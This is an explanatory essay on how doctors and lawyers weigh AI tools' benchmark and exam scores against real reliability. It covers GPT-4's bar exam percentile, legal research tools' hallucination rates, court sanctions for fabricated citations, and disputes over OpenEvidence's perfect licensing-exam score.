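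That last figure matters because doctors are less likely to spot a mistake in a field they don't know well. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the study, adds that most published evaluations of such tools cover diagnosis and exam-style questions. Doctors therefore have the least evidence about how reliable these tools are for the kind of question they ask most.

Citations could explain some of the tool's popularity. A link to the source lowers v, the effort of checking, in the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile. But a citation can also reassure a doctor who never opens it. According to the same commentary, the editorial that accompanied the study warned that a reference doesn't guarantee that the AI has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

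### A free choice of tools

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2026) provides more controlled evidence of which tools doctors choose. In the study, 101 US physicians wrote management plans for six cases each. They could not use AI for two cases, had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. AI assistance improved the plans, and the third condition also showed which tools the physicians chose for themselves.

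OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians used its product in 22.3% of the free-choice responses, compared with 19.8% for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and all other external AI tools combined. The paper presents the tool shares in a chart, and its text doesn't confirm the 22.3%. Both percentages are consistent with the study's 202 free-choice responses, since 22.3% would be 45 responses and 19.8% would be 40. A lead of five responses is small, particularly since each physician gave two responses and could name several tools.

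The headline of OpenEvidence's press release leaves out the word "external". That word also matters, because physicians could use the study's own GPT-5.4 chat in the free-choice condition too. Wu and colleagues report that 72 physicians used this chat on 222 cases. Each physician had two cases in the condition that provided it, so that condition accounts for at most 144 of the 222. If nobody broke the ban on AI in the first condition, at least 78 were in the free-choice condition. That is about 39% of the responses there, well above OpenEvidence's 22.3%.

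This doesn't prove that physicians trusted GPT-5.4 more, since they may have used the chat just because the study made it convenient. The other 29 physicians never sent it a message, even on the two cases for which the researchers had assigned it. The study recorded which resources people used but not whether they knew any tool's exam scores, so it provides little evidence about how such scores influenced them.

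Vendors have promoted the results that suit them. OpenEvidence advised taking NOHARM's benchmark results "with a grain of salt" and instead promoted the share of physicians' choices that went to its own tool. Doximity promoted the benchmark, on which its tool beat leading general-purpose models (Phull, 2026, *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*). The two companies had been suing each other until they reached a settlement, reported in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

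### What a personal trial can reveal

OpenEvidence also argued that a physician can tell within a handful of queries whether an AI meets the standard of medicine. That is probably true of a terrible tool, but a tool that gets one answer in ten wrong has a 59% chance of answering five questions without a mistake (0.9 to the fifth power), and one that gets one in twenty wrong has a 77% chance. A physician who misses some errors is even more likely to think the tool made none.

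Side-by-side trials make differences between AI tools easier to see, but the differences may be small. In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians compared answers from Doximity's tool and a competitor's to their own questions 1,315 times. In 67% of the comparisons, they rated the two answers "nearly the same" or one only a "bit better." When they had a preference, they favored Doximity's tool more than twice as often as the competitor's.

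Since Doximity ran the comparison, the second result deserves more caution than the first. A similar report, Doximity's *Resident Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), acknowledges that participants were paid and that familiarity or interface differences may have influenced their ratings. If doctors can barely tell the answers apart, they might reasonably choose by speed, price or layout, but answers that look alike to a doctor aren't necessarily equally accurate.

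### When relying on AI looks bad

People may also avoid an AI they believe is accurate because using it could make them look less competent. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this with 450 US freelancers hired on Upwork. They sorted 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "truck." After answering each one, they saw the AI's suggestion and could switch to it. Almog truthfully told everyone that the AI was right 85% of the time.

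A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and a higher score improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw only final accuracy for a third of the workers, but for the rest also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was visible switched on 26.2% of images and were 76.4% accurate, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% for the others.

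They held back even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be if they did the same task with AI again. They didn't reject bad suggestions more selectively. In a simulation, randomly reversing the same share of the first group's switches produced almost the same loss of accuracy.

The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose a strength to highlight in public feedback. When the feedback would also mention their AI use, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% when it would not. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong track record made no difference.

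Their fear was reasonable, judging by how workers rated each other. Almog asked some of the workers who returned for the second job to score other workers, and paid them according to how accurate their eventual partner was. They still gave people lower scores for using AI, and three accepted suggestions lowered a score about as much as one wrong answer. In Almog's model, workers who face no penalty should accept the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own, but those who expect a penalty this large should accept it only when they are less than 49% sure.

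The participants in the experiment knew the AI's accuracy on the exact task, which is much better information than an exam score, but they still relied on it less when their use of it was visible. They were not licensed professionals, however, and labeling images carries little risk of a lawsuit. A law firm that rewards efficiency might also see AI use as a good sign. But Almog cites a study of hypothetical cases in which physicians thought colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills, so the concern probably exists in medicine too.

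### What institutions buy, and whether they test it

In a small practice, the buyer and the user are often the same person. In von Wedel and Hagist's study, about two-thirds of the German radiologists owned their practice or were head physicians in a hospital, and this group was more sensitive to price than the others. In a large hospital, someone who never uses the tool may negotiate the contract, and the doctors who use it may never see the price.

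An institution can also change how much its staff use a tool without changing their opinion of it. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reported in December that OpenEvidence was offering hospitals free systemwide deployment within their electronic health records. The company had said in July that physicians' daily use of a tool "cannot be bought, bundled, or engineered into a workflow," but offering a free tool inside the patient record is an attempt at something close to that. If usage rises at these hospitals, convenience will be at least as plausible an explanation as trust.

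Doctors often don't know how their employers make these decisions. In the Doximity survey, only 8% said their organization's process for AI decisions was clear and that they understood its policies, Healthcare Dive reported. About half said the process was still evolving.

A hospital may approve an AI tool without testing it on the hospital's own cases. Phull, Doximity's chief medical officer, says that more than 150 health systems have reviewed, approved and deployed the company's AI tools, but doesn't say what the reviews involved. A review could cover only privacy, security and the contract.

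A library guide from Quinnipiac University describes something closer to local testing. It compares OpenEvidence with UpToDate, an established clinical reference, and lists "unknown" for how current OpenEvidence's information is. It also reports that professors who tried the tool found it missed newer articles, drugs or treatments. Their accounts are anecdotal, but they give doctors a specific weakness to watch for. Neither these accounts nor Doximity's claim shows how common local testing is among hospitals, let alone law firms or banks.

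Institutions can test AI tools much more easily than individuals can, because they can pool cases. A firm with 27 lawyers could divide up the 135 or so contract summaries that a lawyer working alone would have to check, so that each lawyer checks about five. The firm could also use old contracts that its lawyers have already summarized, hide which tool wrote each new summary, and record how serious the errors are.

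Choosing between two good tools takes more test cases than ruling out a bad one. If each tool summarizes a separate set of 100 contracts, and one gets 90 right and the other 94, the difference could easily be luck. A tool that gets only 80 right is very unlikely to be 94% reliable, and a firm can drop it even if it scored well on the bar exam.

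## Lawyers, the bar exam and false citations

Law graduates in most US states must pass the bar exam before they can practice. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-3.5, a close relative of the first ChatGPT model, correctly answered 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions on a practice exam. Guessing would have produced 25%. The paper predicted that a language model would soon pass this part of the exam, and one did about three months later.

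When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most states use, and puts GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. Its introduction also warns that GPT-4 "is not fully reliable" and that users should take care where reliability matters.

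OpenAI credited its collaborators CodeX, a legal technology center at Stanford, and Casetext, a legal software company, with running the exam. Katz, Bommarito and Gao wrote up the experiment with Casetext's co-founder, Pablo Arredondo. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written questions, and the four calculated its total score at about 297 points, above the pass mark in every jurisdiction that uses the exam.

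Casetext had a commercial interest in the result. Two weeks earlier it had launched CoCounsel, a GPT-4 product that searches legal databases and reviews documents. According to LawNext (2023), Casetext said in its press release that the implications of the result "go far beyond passing the bar exam."

One of its customers, the law firm Fisher Phillips, went further. The headline of the firm's announcement, *Casetext's CoCounsel is Powered by OpenAI's GPT-4* (2023), says the tool "proves reliability" by passing the bar exam in the top 10%. But GPT-4 took the exam, not CoCounsel, and the exam didn't involve searching a database or reviewing a client's documents. The headline is an example of human projection. The exam result probably wasn't why the firm bought the tool, though, because Fisher Phillips had helped test CoCounsel and had announced its deployment on March 1, before the result came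 out.

Casetext was more careful about GPT-4 on its own. Its *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys, thousands of hours* acknowledges that many people thought it was too soon for lawyers to rely on the plain model, because it hallucinates and has no access to current law. Casetext claimed that its own engineering had dealt with both problems.

### How the 90th percentile became the 45th

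The claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam depends on both its score and the test-takers it was compared with. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted the score at first and examined the comparison group.

The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's report cites no source for its figure. Katz and colleagues mention the 90th percentile only in a footnote, which refers to a chart from "a recent exam administration." Martínez found that Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart, while GPT-4's score is at about the 68th on the latest available July chart.

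The two charts differ because most people who take the exam in February have already failed it. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 test takers were repeating the exam. Repeaters score much lower, so the median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

July test takers include repeaters too, about 23% nationally. To compare GPT-4 with first-time takers only, Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve. Their average on the multiple-choice half was 143.8, and examiners scale the written half to match, so the average total is about 287.6. The spread can be worked out from a pass rate. If the pass mark is x, the average is μ, and the share of people who fail corresponds to a point z standard deviations from the average, then the standard deviation is

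σ = (x − μ) / z.

Martínez used New York's pass mark and pass rate. The resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. That puts GPT-4 roughly 0.3 standard deviations above the average, ahead of 62% of first-time takers.

The last step removes everyone who failed. At 270, the most common pass mark, about 31 of every 100 first-time takers fail. GPT-4 beat 62 of the 100, but 31 of those 62 failed, so it beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its results table gives the 45th, which matches this arithmetic.)

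| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile for written work is the most striking number in the table and the least reliable. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, but some of those people pass the exam because they do well on the multiple-choice half. Including them would raise GPT-4's percentile a little.

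There are also doubts about the essay score itself, but these suggest it may have been too high. Katz and colleagues had no official rubric, so they graded the essays by comparing them with "good" answers published by Maryland. The scores of those answers are unknown. The graders were lawyers without training in bar exam grading, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. If the true score were nine points lower, the essays would fall below the 5th percentile of those who passed. Katz and colleagues replied in their paper that they had used several reviewers, and that any error was unlikely to change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed. Martínez largely agrees, since the total was 28 points above the usual pass mark.

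VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject the lower percentile. Martínez's choice of group seems right if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with working lawyers, as he argues in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. But a percentile doesn't show how often the model is wrong. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, and 75.6% when Martínez replicated the test. "One answer in four is wrong" would have been a more useful headline for anyone deciding whether to delegate work to it, and that figure doesn't depend on who else took the exam.

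GPT-4's multiple-choice score on the bar exam depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the questions right when it was only told to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples and a detailed description of the task. Among people who passed the exam, those scores would rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

### Better models, same exam

These results are now out of date. Martínez cites GPT-4's grades on law school finals, which ranged from C− in criminal law to B in tax. In 2025, law professors at the University of Maryland gave eight finals to OpenAI's o3 model, which earned grades from B to A+, including an A+ in property law, where GPT-4 had received a B−. Its lowest grade was in administrative law, partly because its training data predated the 2024 Supreme Court decision that overturned a central doctrine of the field. Today's leading models are much stronger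 than o3.

A bar exam pass no longer helps anyone choose between leading models. Researchers have built larger tests, such as *LEXam* (2025), which draws on 340 law exams. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) trained openly available models specifically for the bar exam, and acknowledges that it cannot guarantee what they had seen before the experiment. OpenAI checked which exam questions GPT-4 had seen in training, scored it with and without them, and reported the lower score, so simple memorization of the exam is not a good explanation for its pass.

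The exam covers only part of a lawyer's job. It consists of 200 multiple-choice questions, six short essays, and two longer tasks for which the examiners supply all the sources. It tests general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state. Martínez points out that although people take the exam closed-book, a model trained on a huge amount of legal text effectively takes it open-book.

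| Legal task | Closest part of the exam | What the exam leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding authority | Essays on general legal rules | Searching for a real case that supports the point |
| Checking that a case is still good law | None | Later decisions that overturn or weaken it |
| Drafting a brief | Longer tasks with sources supplied | Choosing the sources, and knowing the client's earlier arguments |

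The o3 model's mistake in administrative law belongs in the second row. A person who graduated before the decision would make the same mistake without a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a case.

Current models have trouble with the third row. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) summarizes the legal AI company Harvey's 2026 tests of AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. That description doesn't include an error rate, but a lawyer could easily miss these mistakes because the cases are real and the writing looks normal.

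### Research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Legal publishers offered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a remedy for invented cases. The software first searches a legal database for relevant documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations," and a Thomson Reuters executive said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research tool.

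For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to AI legal research tools in spring 2024. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam prep course. Another 70 depended on place or date, such as questions about overturned cases, and 30 asked for simple facts. The remaining 22 contained a false premise, to test whether the tools would correct it.

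The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. They counted a refusal, or a correct answer without citations, as incomplete. This definition of hallucination is much stricter than checking whether the cited case exists. LexisNexis's claim was about linked citations, so a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would satisfy it.

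| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how refusals can make a tool look better than it is. Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated on about as many questions as Lexis+ AI, but it gave far fewer complete answers.

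Thomson Reuters expanded Westlaw's tool after buying Casetext for $650 million. The tool appears to have run on GPT-4, the model with the famous bar exam score. Even with access to one of the world's best law libraries, it produced a false or unsupported statement in a third of its answers. Hallucinations remained common on general research questions, the group that included the bar prep material. Magesh and colleagues graded everything the tool wrote, whereas an examiner marking multiple-choice answers sees only the chosen letter.

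The errors were often basic. For several decisions, Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of what the court had held. Its output also included a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which is impossible on a question of federal law. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as valid and cited the case that had overturned it. When asked about a fictional judge's notable opinions, it returned a real opinion by a different judge. The links led to real decisions, so a lawyer would have had to read them to notice anything wrong.

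Thomson Reuters refused three times to give the researchers access to its main research tool, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. The company let them test the main tool only after they had published their first results. It also objected that its own tests, which used the kinds of question customers ask, had shown about 90% accuracy. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, so those didn't lower the results, though this type of objection is reasonable because a test full of trick questions would exaggerate the errors. Answer length may be a better defense, since a single false statement was enough to fail an answer and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

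LexisNexis released a new version after the test and explained that it had promised only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations, "not perfection." A lawyer who had skimmed the original advertisement might be surprised that the promise covers so little.

The grading also involved judgment. A fourth person rechecked 48 answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time. Any one figure could therefore be off, but not by enough to make 17% or 33% "nearly zero."

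Newer tools do better. In October 2025, the testing firm Vals AI compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without AI. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters had a product in the comparison, so it doesn't show how much the tools from 2024 have improved. But it includes a human baseline, which the earlier test lacked, and lawyers who refuse to use any tool that makes mistakes should take it seriously.

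Courts have seen errors from research tools too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals decision, as an example of RAG systems still hallucinating. But lawyers and self-represented litigants who filed hallucinated material were most often using chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

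### Trials with law students

Two randomized trials with law students give some idea of what happens when a person works with an AI tool, which tests of the tool alone don't show. In the first, published in 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had 60 students complete four writing tasks, using GPT-4 on some and no AI on others. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. The weakest students gained the most.

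Schwarcz and colleagues ran a larger trial with newer systems in 2025. The students did six tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview reasoning model, with a RAG-based legal tool called Vincent AI, or with no AI. This time, both systems improved quality as well as speed. The o1-preview model deepened the analysis more but introduced some hallucinations. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI.

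That last result supports giving a model access to real sources, and it also shows that people working alone make mistakes. Neither trial measured whether a bar exam score affected how closely the students checked. The students also had no client or filing deadline, and deadlines feature in several of the cases that reached the courts.

### What lawyers told the courts

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief on March 1, 2023, that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, told the court he had assumed ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine and believed it "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own." When he couldn't find one of the cases elsewhere, he supposed it was unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it said yes.

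Schwartz's brief came two weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4, so that model's exam score didn't mislead him. The publicly known bar exam result at the time was GPT-3.5's failure. His mistake about ChatGPT was more basic than overestimating its skill, because he thought he was looking things up. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading the cases, relying on Schwartz rather than on AI.

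Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He was most troubled that they stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers had questioned them. As Hicks recounts, Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" a line that appeals courts have since quoted to other lawyers.

The publicity didn't prevent a repeat, though many people had expected it to. Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the case in 2023, had hoped it would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, but later called that assumption naive. Some lawyers were still unaware of the risk. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were invented. The lawyer had drafted the brief himself, asked ChatGPT to improve the writing, and said he hadn't known it might make up legal sources.

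By 2026, it was harder to believe that a lawyer didn't know AI could invent citations. In August, a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one attorney's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October, a New York federal judge ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, having already ended the case as a punishment. A payment that large makes skipping a check more expensive for the attorney, but losing the case is worse for the client, who didn't choose the tool.

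The third decision, from Delaware in November, shows how responsibility can become unclear when several lawyers share a filing. A federal magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. He perhaps trusted his colleagues, but he also lacked time, which better information about AI wouldn't have given him.

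Other lawyers knew the risk. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes one who filed a brief with nonexistent quotations from real cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When told of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm. In June 2026, Masnick reported on the technology site Techdirt that lawyers for an advocacy group had been caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more of them.

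These two groups of lawyers need different remedies. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a search engine would benefit from being told plainly that it can invent cases. That wouldn't help the chair of an AI subcommittee. For him, checking citations has to become easier to do or harder to skip, for example through software that looks up every citation before a brief can be filed.

Cost can't explain why lawyers skip the simplest check, which is looking up whether a cited case exists. Suppose that looking up a citation takes $5 worth of a lawyer's time and that a fake one leads to a $5,000 fine. By the earlier formula, the lookup is worthwhile if more than one citation in 1,000 is fake. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that Hicks writes for, offers a free lookup tool. A lookup only establishes that the case exists. The lawyer still has to read the case carefully to find out whether it supports the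 argument, and use a citator to find out whether it is still good law.

Lawyers' explanations to a judge who is about to punish them are also imperfect evidence of what they believed, because ignorance sounds better than carelessness. Still, the lawyers in these cases cited unfamiliarity, haste and reliance on colleagues, and nobody blamed an exam score. If exam scores contributed, they probably did so indirectly, by making AI seem generally competent at law. Court records are unlikely to show that influence, because a lawyer may not notice it.

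### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the best-known count in a public database, which had 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* explains that the database covers legal decisions about hallucinated AI content, mostly fake citations, rather than every fake citation or use of AI in court.

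eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that the total rose from 149 to 690 between June and December 2025. The number of new cases then fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter when Robert's article appeared, a little more than halfway through the quarter.

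Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. In the United States, about 60% involved self-represented people and 40% involved lawyers as of June 2026, by UNC Law Library's reading of the database. The database covers other countries less thoroughly because their court records are harder to get. A separate UK tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

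Charlotin considers hallucinations a minor problem overall: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The database's 2,334 cases are few compared with the millions of documents that people file in court each year. But UNC Law Library's reviewer objects that the count includes only people who got caught and whose judge then wrote about it. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, so the database can't provide an error rate. It is also much better at capturing invented cases, which an opponent can expose quickly, than misread ones.

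### The duty to verify

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. A lawyer who relies on AI output, or submits it to a court, without an appropriate degree of independent verification could violate the duty of competence. The duty of candor forbids false statements to a court, so a lawyer must check the citations and the analysis before filing anything.

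How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives an example similar to our lawyer's contract. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not need to read all of them if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. The opinion doesn't use the term, but this is a test of task-level reliability. It also doesn't specify how many contracts the smaller set should contain, and a handful would prove very little.

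It also suggests that tools built for legal work may need less checking, particularly when the lawyer has had good experience with them. Experience with a tool on the same task is a sound reason to check less, and a stronger one than the tool having been built for lawyers, given how poorly Westlaw's tool performed in the Stanford test that same spring.

Little evidence suggests that the opinion changed behavior by itself. Recorded cases surged after it, but AI use was also growing fast, so cases could have multiplied even if each user became more careful. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

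Charlotin attributes the decline in 2026 largely to better models and tools, so it may not be a delayed effect of the rules. Courts evidently didn't think existing duties were enough. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help separate the two explanations. Both groups benefit from better models, but professional conduct rules bind only the lawyers. If those rules are working, lawyers' share of new cases should fall. The published totals don't settle this, because they combine several years of cases and don't show how quickly AI use has grown in each group.

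## OpenEvidence and the perfect medical licensing exam score

Medicine's counterpart to the bar exam is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take in three steps. On August 15, 2025, OpenEvidence (2025) announced that it had created the first AI to score 100% on it. Lawyers had a reason to check GPT-4's work because it had missed about one in four of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, but a perfect score doesn't give doctors that reason.

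Researchers have since tested OpenEvidence on exam questions, health conversations, doctors' own questions and real consultations. It ranked near the bottom in some of these tests and at the top in others.

### What the 100% measured

OpenEvidence published its AI's explanation of every question on what it called "an official" USMLE. The announcement doesn't state how many questions there were, how many attempts the system had, or whether the questions were in its training data. The exam was probably a practice test, since the company could hardly have posted explanations of questions that examiners still use. Its previous record, a score of over 90% in 2023, was on the official 2022 sample exam (Roger, 2023, *OpenEvidence's gen AI bests ChatGPT, Med-PaLM 2 on US medical licensing exam*).

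If the 2025 exam had 300 questions and the system had never seen them, a perfect score would support an error rate below 1% on similar questions, by the 3/n rule of thumb. The score would support much less if the system had already seen the answers. The lead over other models was also small. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97% in OpenEvidence's own evaluation.

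The score may not have belonged to the product doctors were using. OpenEvidence said it came from a new AI system that teaches the reasoning behind each answer, which the company offered free as a study aid. The company's founder, Daniel Nadler, agreed that a USMLE score was not the best way to evaluate OpenEvidence in a clinical context. He told Fierce Healthcare that the result was "just strictly applicable to helping future doctors" prepare for the exam, a caveat the press release doesn't include.

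### Growth before and after the score

Most figures on OpenEvidence's adoption come from the company. In the August 2025 announcement, it said that over 40% of US physicians used its platform and claimed that more than 65,000 US clinicians were registering each month. By July 2026, it claimed that a majority of US physicians used it daily, on average. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1 billion in February 2025 and $12 billion in January 2026.

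The perfect score can't explain the 40%, which the company reported in the same press release. A funding round at a $3.5 billion valuation also came a month before the score. Growth continued afterward, but that doesn't show that the score contributed to it. Nadler doubts that benchmarks matter much to doctors. "Academics like talking about them," he said in Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

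Independent evidence grew much more slowly. A systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, found only 11 peer-reviewed evaluations up to January 2026. OpenEvidence avoided made-up citations and did best on questions that guidelines answer directly. Its accuracy varied in complex cases, and it sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited correctly.

### 448 out of 500

A month after the announcement, researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, began typing exam questions into OpenEvidence's website. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used 500 questions drawn at random from MedQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the USMLE. OpenEvidence got 448 right (89.6%) and missed 52. A system with a true error rate of 1% would have missed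 about five.

They also used 500 prompts from HealthBench, which OpenAI released to test open-ended answers in health conversations. GPT-4.1, also an OpenAI model, checked each answer against a list of criteria and awarded points for accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
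| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

OpenEvidence's and Claude's MedQA scores were too close to separate statistically, but the gap on HealthBench was much larger. Vishwanath and colleagues compared the two clinical tools as a group with the three general models as a group, and found the tools clearly worse on completeness, communication and awareness of context. They reported no such gap in accuracy. A doctor who wants a short, correct answer might accept weaker communication but would still mind a tool that leaves things out.

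An expanded version appeared in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, 2026, with newer general models and three AI graders instead of one. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the same MedQA scores as before for the two clinical tools, which suggests the researchers reused the tools' 2025 answers. On HealthBench, OpenEvidence's score fell from 74.3% to 62.6%, and the top GPT model's fell from 97.0% to 88.0%. If OpenEvidence's answers were the same, the change in grading alone lowered its score by about 12 points.

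Peer reviewers worried that general models might have trained on the benchmark answers, so the researchers added 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that three doctors from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system produced it. The general models won again, and Palmer reports that OpenEvidence tied with the AI summaries in Google's search results.

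### The objections

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It said that the general models had seen the benchmark answers, and that the team hadn't explained how it selected the 100 real questions or disclosed a conflict of interest. According to OpenEvidence, NYU had asked for access to the company's software to build a competing product, and the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Spichak notes that the team submitted the paper in December 2025. Eric Oermann, the paper's senior author, said that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results.

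The conflict matters more for the NYU questions than for MedQA and HealthBench, where the team sampled at random from public sets. The published supplement includes only examples of the NYU questions, so outsiders can't check how they were selected. UpToDate also objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce it.

Contamination is a more serious problem for the public benchmarks, but it applies to OpenEvidence's headline score too. Nadler told Palmer that the study compared models that had the test answers in their training data with one that had made "the active choice not to." If so, the general models' scores may be too high, but 89.6% is a reasonable estimate of how OpenEvidence did in 2025 on exam questions it hadn't seen. That is about ten points below the company's own figure. The 100% would be better evidence only if OpenEvidence showed that the official exam was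 new to its system.

In the same July 2026 article, Nadler said OpenEvidence would give researchers access only for certain kinds of tests, which excluded multiple-choice benchmarks. Bruce reported that the company announced a second perfect score that September, this one on a benchmark of medical licensing questions.

### A blind comparison by 149 doctors

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers took 620 questions that doctors had recently asked OpenEvidence, such as when to recheck a patient's blood sugar after delivery. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty saw two unlabeled answers and judged which was better.

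OpenEvidence came first on accuracy, usefulness, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. The main measure was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

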